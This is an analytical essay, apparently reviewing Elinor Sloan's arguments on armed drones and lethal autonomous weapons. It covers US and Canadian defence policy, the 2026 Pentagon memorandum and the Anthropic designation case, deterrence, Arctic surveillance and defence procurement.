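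Others have made the opposite mistake. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an American colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required a human to authorise every engagement. The policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves officials to decide what is appropriate.

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the senior reviews but exempted supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The exempted uses are close to the contests between machines that Sloan recommends. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the approval process without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive did not cover the CIA, which has been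 actively involved in using armed drones, and again called for a treaty.

### Trump's memorandum, Anthropic and the UN

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. It also requires a review every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defense secretary in a letter that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. Gallego (2026) added that an adversary might manipulate an American weapon to cause such an incident, hoping the host country would close its bases to US forces.

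The deadline fell in early September, and three months later there was no clear public sign that the Pentagon had issued the update. The terms also remain in dispute. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the June memorandum also bars AI companies from withdrawing a model from military use on their own, even over safety concerns.

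On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

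The appeals court's ruling concerns how the government may treat a supplier. It is relevant to who can restrain autonomous weapons, but it does not settle whether those weapons are lawful. Sloan leaves restraint to civilian and military leaders, and she does not consider in her chapter that a company might refuse to let its software make the decision to kill.

Progress on international rules has been slow. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group had to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country that doesn't want to limit its options can block a text.

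### The submarine precedent

Sloan ends her chapter with a warning from history. She writes, without citing a source, that America reversed its decades-old ethical prohibition on unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. She advises policymakers to consider what might change their view of lethal autonomous robots just as dramatically.

Sloan is right about the timing. On 7 December 1941, a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan, which allowed submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. But the naval historian Joel Holwitt showed in *"Execute against Japan"* (2009) that naval leaders had worked out the policy before the attack, although the United States had accepted a treaty in 1930 that required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking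 it.

Holwitt's history supports Sloan's view that an ethical limit can give way, and it should worry anyone who expects a treaty to hold in a major war. If peacetime planning prepared the reversal, policymakers may learn more from a government's present plans than from its guesses about a future shock.

The Navy could act quickly because it already had the submarines. Similarly, a country that builds large numbers of lethal remote-controlled robots, as Sloan recommends, may need little more than new software and a new order to let them choose targets. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for unmanned systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Officials describe its mission as building cheap unmanned forces in quantity, and the description does not mention who will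 choose the targets.

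## Deterrence, arms control and advice to the Canadian government

Deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading the adversary that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. The fullest statement on robots and deterrence under Sloan's name is in a report advising the prime minister, which a University of Ottawa working group published in November 2015, just after Canada had elected a new government. The group's five members included Sloan and Stéfanie von Hlatky, who co-edited the volume containing Sloan's chapter on robots. Because the report was joint, its claims cannot be attributed to Sloan alone.

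McRae, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in *Canada's International Security and Defence Policy* (2015) that information technology, aerospace engineering and robotics could together upend traditional ideas of deterrence and the balance of power. They thought swarms of drones might soon operate autonomously from a single airborne platform. Such a swarm would be much more precise than a bombing run and could wreck an opponent's critical infrastructure. Governments and non-state groups would increasingly be able to use these weapons against Canadian forces abroad or against Canada itself.

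The group did not explain in detail how this would weaken deterrence, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A government can deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by making the attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attacker could use a hundred small drones to destroy the transformers that supply Toronto with electricity. If nobody could tell who sent them, the threat of punishment would do little to deter the attack. An effective defence might also be too expensive to maintain if each drone cost far less than the missile needed to stop it.

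The group also considered what would happen if software could track an opponent's forces in real time. The opponent might destroy the satellites that supply the data, and the group asked whether that would start a war. Tracking could be dangerous even without such an attack, because a country that fears losing its missile launchers before it can retaliate has a reason to fire them early.

Ukraine provided a partial test in June 2025, when it launched more than a hundred drones from lorries near Russian air bases and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not prevent the raid, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been fighting a full-scale war for more than three years, so the raid is weak evidence of whether drones would tempt a country to start one.

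### Who would accept a limit

McRae and colleagues asked whether countries could agree to regulate "killer robots". One obstacle they saw was that a country with a lead in the technology may refuse to limit itself until its closest competitors start to deploy similar weapons. By then, an agreement would require several armed forces to give up weapons they already own.

They offered the prime minister no way to avoid this. In their chapter on new technology, they recommended international rules on behaviour in cyberspace, security checks on investment by foreign state-owned companies, and a committee of senior officials on cyber threats, but nothing on robots.

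Two years after Sloan's article, the German scholars Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, took the argument further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (*Survival*, 2017). They argued that autonomous weapons would spread easily, encourage an arms race and make crises harder to control. They saw the short duration of any lead as a reason to negotiate limits early.

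Sloan worries about a force that has to fight without autonomous weapons, while Altmann and Sauer worry about what happens when both sides have them. For example, two navies might have armed drones patrolling the same strait during a crisis. If one drone mistook a reflection for a missile launch and fired, and the other side's drones fired back, the exchange could be over before either admiral knew it had begun. Both navies would then be closer to war, even though each had a good reason to buy the drones.

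Sloan's limit on lethal autonomy does not remove this danger, because the drones in the strait are likely to meet only other machines. No one dies in the first exchange, but either government may treat the loss of its drones as an attack. Preventing accidental escalation would require other measures, such as an agreed distance between patrols or a rule that drones may not return fire without permission.

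Sloan's textbook *Modern Military Strategy* discusses deterrence alongside nuclear power and covers new technology in a later part, but swarms that can threaten power grids or bombers belong in both discussions.

Sloan's advice on deterrence has relied on soldiers. In June 2016 she told the Standing Senate Committee on National Security and Defence (2016) that her "number one recommendation" was to support the effort to strengthen forces in the Baltic region against Russian aggression. The working group had suggested a small, politically symbolic deployment to Poland or a Baltic state. A small force could not stop a Russian army, but Russia would have to kill Canadians to get past it. By Gartzke's reasoning, Canada could not send the same signal with drones.

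Sloan also told the senators that one can never be sure deterrence has worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Any claim that robots have upended deterrence is hard to test for the same reason. If an attack happens, deterrence has failed, but if none happens, the drones may have made no difference or the adversary may never have planned to attack.

### Sloan's part in the 2016 defence review

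The new Canadian government began reviewing defence policy in 2016. It planned to take public comments until the end of July and publish a new policy in early 2017, according to its consultation document, *Defence Policy Review* (2016).

Sloan was not on the minister's advisory panel. The Government of Canada's *Ministerial Advisory Panel on Canada's Defence Policy Review* (2016) lists four members: Louise Arbour, a former Supreme Court judge; Bill Graham, a former defence minister; Raymond Henault, a retired general; and Margaret Purdy, a former senior security official. The panel met monthly without outside stakeholders, according to a ministerial answer published by openparliament.ca.

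According to the Department of National Defence's *Defence policy review* (2016), the government also invited experts to seven roundtables between April and July. A fuller summary from the Government of Canada (2016) lists participants, including von Hlatky in Montreal. Sloan is not on the lists for Vancouver, Toronto, Yellowknife, Edmonton, Montreal or Ottawa.

Sloan testified before two parliamentary committees. On 12 April she appeared before a House of Commons committee studying how ready Canada's air forces were to defend North America. On 20 June she appeared before the Senate committee, which was studying the defence review and Canada's possible part in United Nations peace operations.

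### Watching the Arctic

Sloan's main concern in April was a Russian cruise missile, the Kh-101. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence (*Evidence*, 2016) that it was believed to have a range of 3,000 to 5,000 kilometres and could reach North America from Russian airspace or waters. Russia had fired it at targets in Syria the previous autumn. Cruise missiles fly low, which makes them hard to detect and harder to intercept. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that guards the continent's airspace, had only a limited ability to detect them.

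Sloan thought that radar aircraft probably did most of the missile detection, although the details were classified. They were a poor long-term answer because an aircraft has to be in the air to detect a missile. Canada's patrol aircraft had a similar weakness, since they passed over the Arctic only periodically. Sloan recommended satellites and high-altitude drones such as the Global Hawk for persistent surveillance. Canada planned to launch three radar satellites from 2018, but she thought it might need five. She also considered ground-based sensors useful, though the size of the territory made it hard to decide where to put them.

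This matches the advice in her chapter, but the Arctic poses a problem that she did not raise with the committee. According to the government's consultation document, the Canadian forces had no dedicated satellite coverage above 65 degrees north, which made it harder to control equipment there and to send data in real time. Autonomy might let a Global Hawk keep flying without a link, but the aircraft would still need communications satellites to send a warning of an incoming missile.

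In March 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would work with Australia on a long-range radar for the Arctic. The radar bounces signals off the upper atmosphere to detect objects beyond the horizon. Canada thus chose a ground-based system for part of its Arctic surveillance. Because the radar can be located far from the area it monitors, it eases Sloan's worry about where to put the sensors.

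### Missile defence

In 2005 Canada decided not to take part in the American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, a decision Sloan called "illogical". Canada already helped to detect missiles through NORAD, but its commanders had no say in whether to intercept one, even if it were heading for Churchill, Manitoba, and shooting it down might cause damage on the ground. She thought a more likely risk was that the United States would not share everything detected by the sensors it had added since 2005.

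Her argument is stronger on information and influence than on protection. Joining would not by itself give Canada any interceptors, and she acknowledged that the United States might defend Canadian territory anyway, depending on the extent of the defended area, which was classified. She also expected that joining would now require money as well as a political commitment.

Some experts at the roundtables agreed with Sloan that joining would be useful, and a few thought it would be a fairly cheap way to gain credibility in Washington. Others objected that the system was expensive, unproven and potentially destabilising. Sloan told the House committee that the interceptors in California and Alaska were meant for North Korean missiles. At the Yellowknife roundtable, participants pointed out that Russia and China had both believed they were the targets when the United States added interceptors.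 One participant argued that treating North Korea mainly as a defence problem would make disarmament less likely.

The government's 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, left Canada outside the system. Sloan had wanted the 2016 review to settle whether Canada should take part, but the question was still open in May 2025, when Carney confirmed that Canada was discussing a part in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield.

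### Drones for peacekeepers, and a question about fighters

Sloan told the Senate committee that drones for intelligence and surveillance were "absolutely critical" to peacekeepers, and that no force should deploy without them or without transport helicopters. During the Cold War, peacekeepers usually patrolled a buffer zone between two states that controlled their armies. In the civil wars that followed, nobody controlled all the fighters, and peacekeepers faced roadside bombs and direct attack. McRae and colleagues had described drones in Afghanistan that stayed in the air for hours, watching for people planting bombs along roads that Canadian troops used.

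In 2002, Sloan imagined a zone of sensors and precision weapons that would have suited the older kind of mission. By 2016, she was asking for drones that would help soldiers see, while the soldiers carried the "lethal firepower".

At the House committee, the Conservative MP Cheryl Gallant asked Sloan whether more sophisticated drones would make fighter jets obsolete. Gallant then criticised past delays in buying aircraft and asked whether the government should choose a new fighter sooner. Sloan answered only the last question, saying she wanted a decision right away because the existing CF-18s would reach the end of their lives in about 2025.

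Sloan did not address obsolescence, but little can be inferred from that, given how the question ended. Later in the session she said that Canada would want its next fighter to fly for at least 40 years. She evidently expected fighters to remain useful for decades, but she did not say how Canada would divide the work between fighters and drones.

### What Canada decided about armed drones

*Strong, Secure, Engaged* promised a drone for both surveillance and precision strikes, and committed the Canadian forces to "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Sloan's chapter supports buying armed drones that people control remotely, but her limit on what such machines may decide is much clearer than the government's. Like the Pentagon's similar phrase, the government's leaves officials to decide what is "appropriate." It could mean that a person approves every shot, or that a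 person switches on a weapon and lets it search for targets.

Many experts at the Toronto roundtable wanted Canada to buy more drones, for example to monitor the Arctic and forest fires. But several warned that American strikes in Pakistan were increasingly hitting low-level figures, and that Canada would have to manage the same risk. Another expert described a drone operator in Antigonish, Nova Scotia, who attacks targets in central Africa and develops post-traumatic stress disorder. This example complicates Sloan's argument that operators benefit from being far from the rush of combat. Distance protects them from enemy fire and may give them time to think, but they still see the results of their attacks.

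Canada has shifted its position on a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2019 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed his foreign minister to support international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. In 2023 Canada joined the United States, Britain and several other allies in a narrower proposal at the UN talks in Geneva, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law. This proposal is closer to Sloan's legal argument than to the campaign for a ban, but it would not settle her ethical doubt about machines that comply with the law and still kill people.

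### Buying technology before it is out of date

Canada ordered 11 armed MQ-9B drones in December 2023 and expected the first in 2028, eleven years after promising them. Sloan had long been concerned about such delays. In 2014 she wrote a report on why they had become normal in Canadian defence procurement, and an MP praised the report at the April 2016 hearing. In 2020 she and eight co-authors published *Toward Agile Procurement for National Defence: Matching the Pace of Technological Change* with the Canadian Global Affairs Institute and the Canadian Defence and Security Network (Canadian Global Affairs Institute, 2020).

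In a traditional purchase, the armed forces write down everything a machine must do before companies compete to build it. The government then signs a contract for the whole fleet. Suppose an army orders 500 drones with a particular radio. If an enemy learns to jam that radio before delivery, the army must either renegotiate the contract or accept drones that may not work.

An agile purchase starts with a problem, such as finding artillery 30 kilometres away, and proceeds in cycles. The army might buy 50 drones, fly them for six months and then change the radio before ordering the next 50, so that any mistakes affect only a small batch. It can also stop or switch suppliers, provided the first contract has not tied it to one company's parts and software.

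This appealed to people in Canadian defence because, as roundtable participants in Toronto had complained, procurement often took decades while technology changed in three months. That complaint only partly applies to a warship, whose hull can serve for decades. McRae and colleagues expected major equipment bought in 2015 to remain in use for 30 to 40 years. A navy could still buy the hull in the traditional way and replace its drones, sensors and software in cycles.

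Cycles also have drawbacks. An army that keeps changing its drones needs several sets of spare parts and has to retrain its operators, and Parliament has to approve spending before anyone knows what the final version will look like. Companies may hesitate too. Defence executives at the Ottawa roundtable said they needed more certainty about what the government would buy before they could invest in new ideas, and a first order for 50 drones gives them little of that.

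The executives also complained that the government added cost and delay by routinely demanding intellectual property rights in its contracts. They wanted it to demand these rights only where it clearly needed them. There is a strong case that it needs them for software that must change every few months, because a government without the right to modify the software has to wait for the supplier.

Faster buying also makes Sloan's limit on lethal machines harder to enforce, because any of the frequent software updates could let a drone choose its own targets. A legal review before purchase would not catch this, so the government would have to review every update that changes what the drone can attack or who decides to attack.
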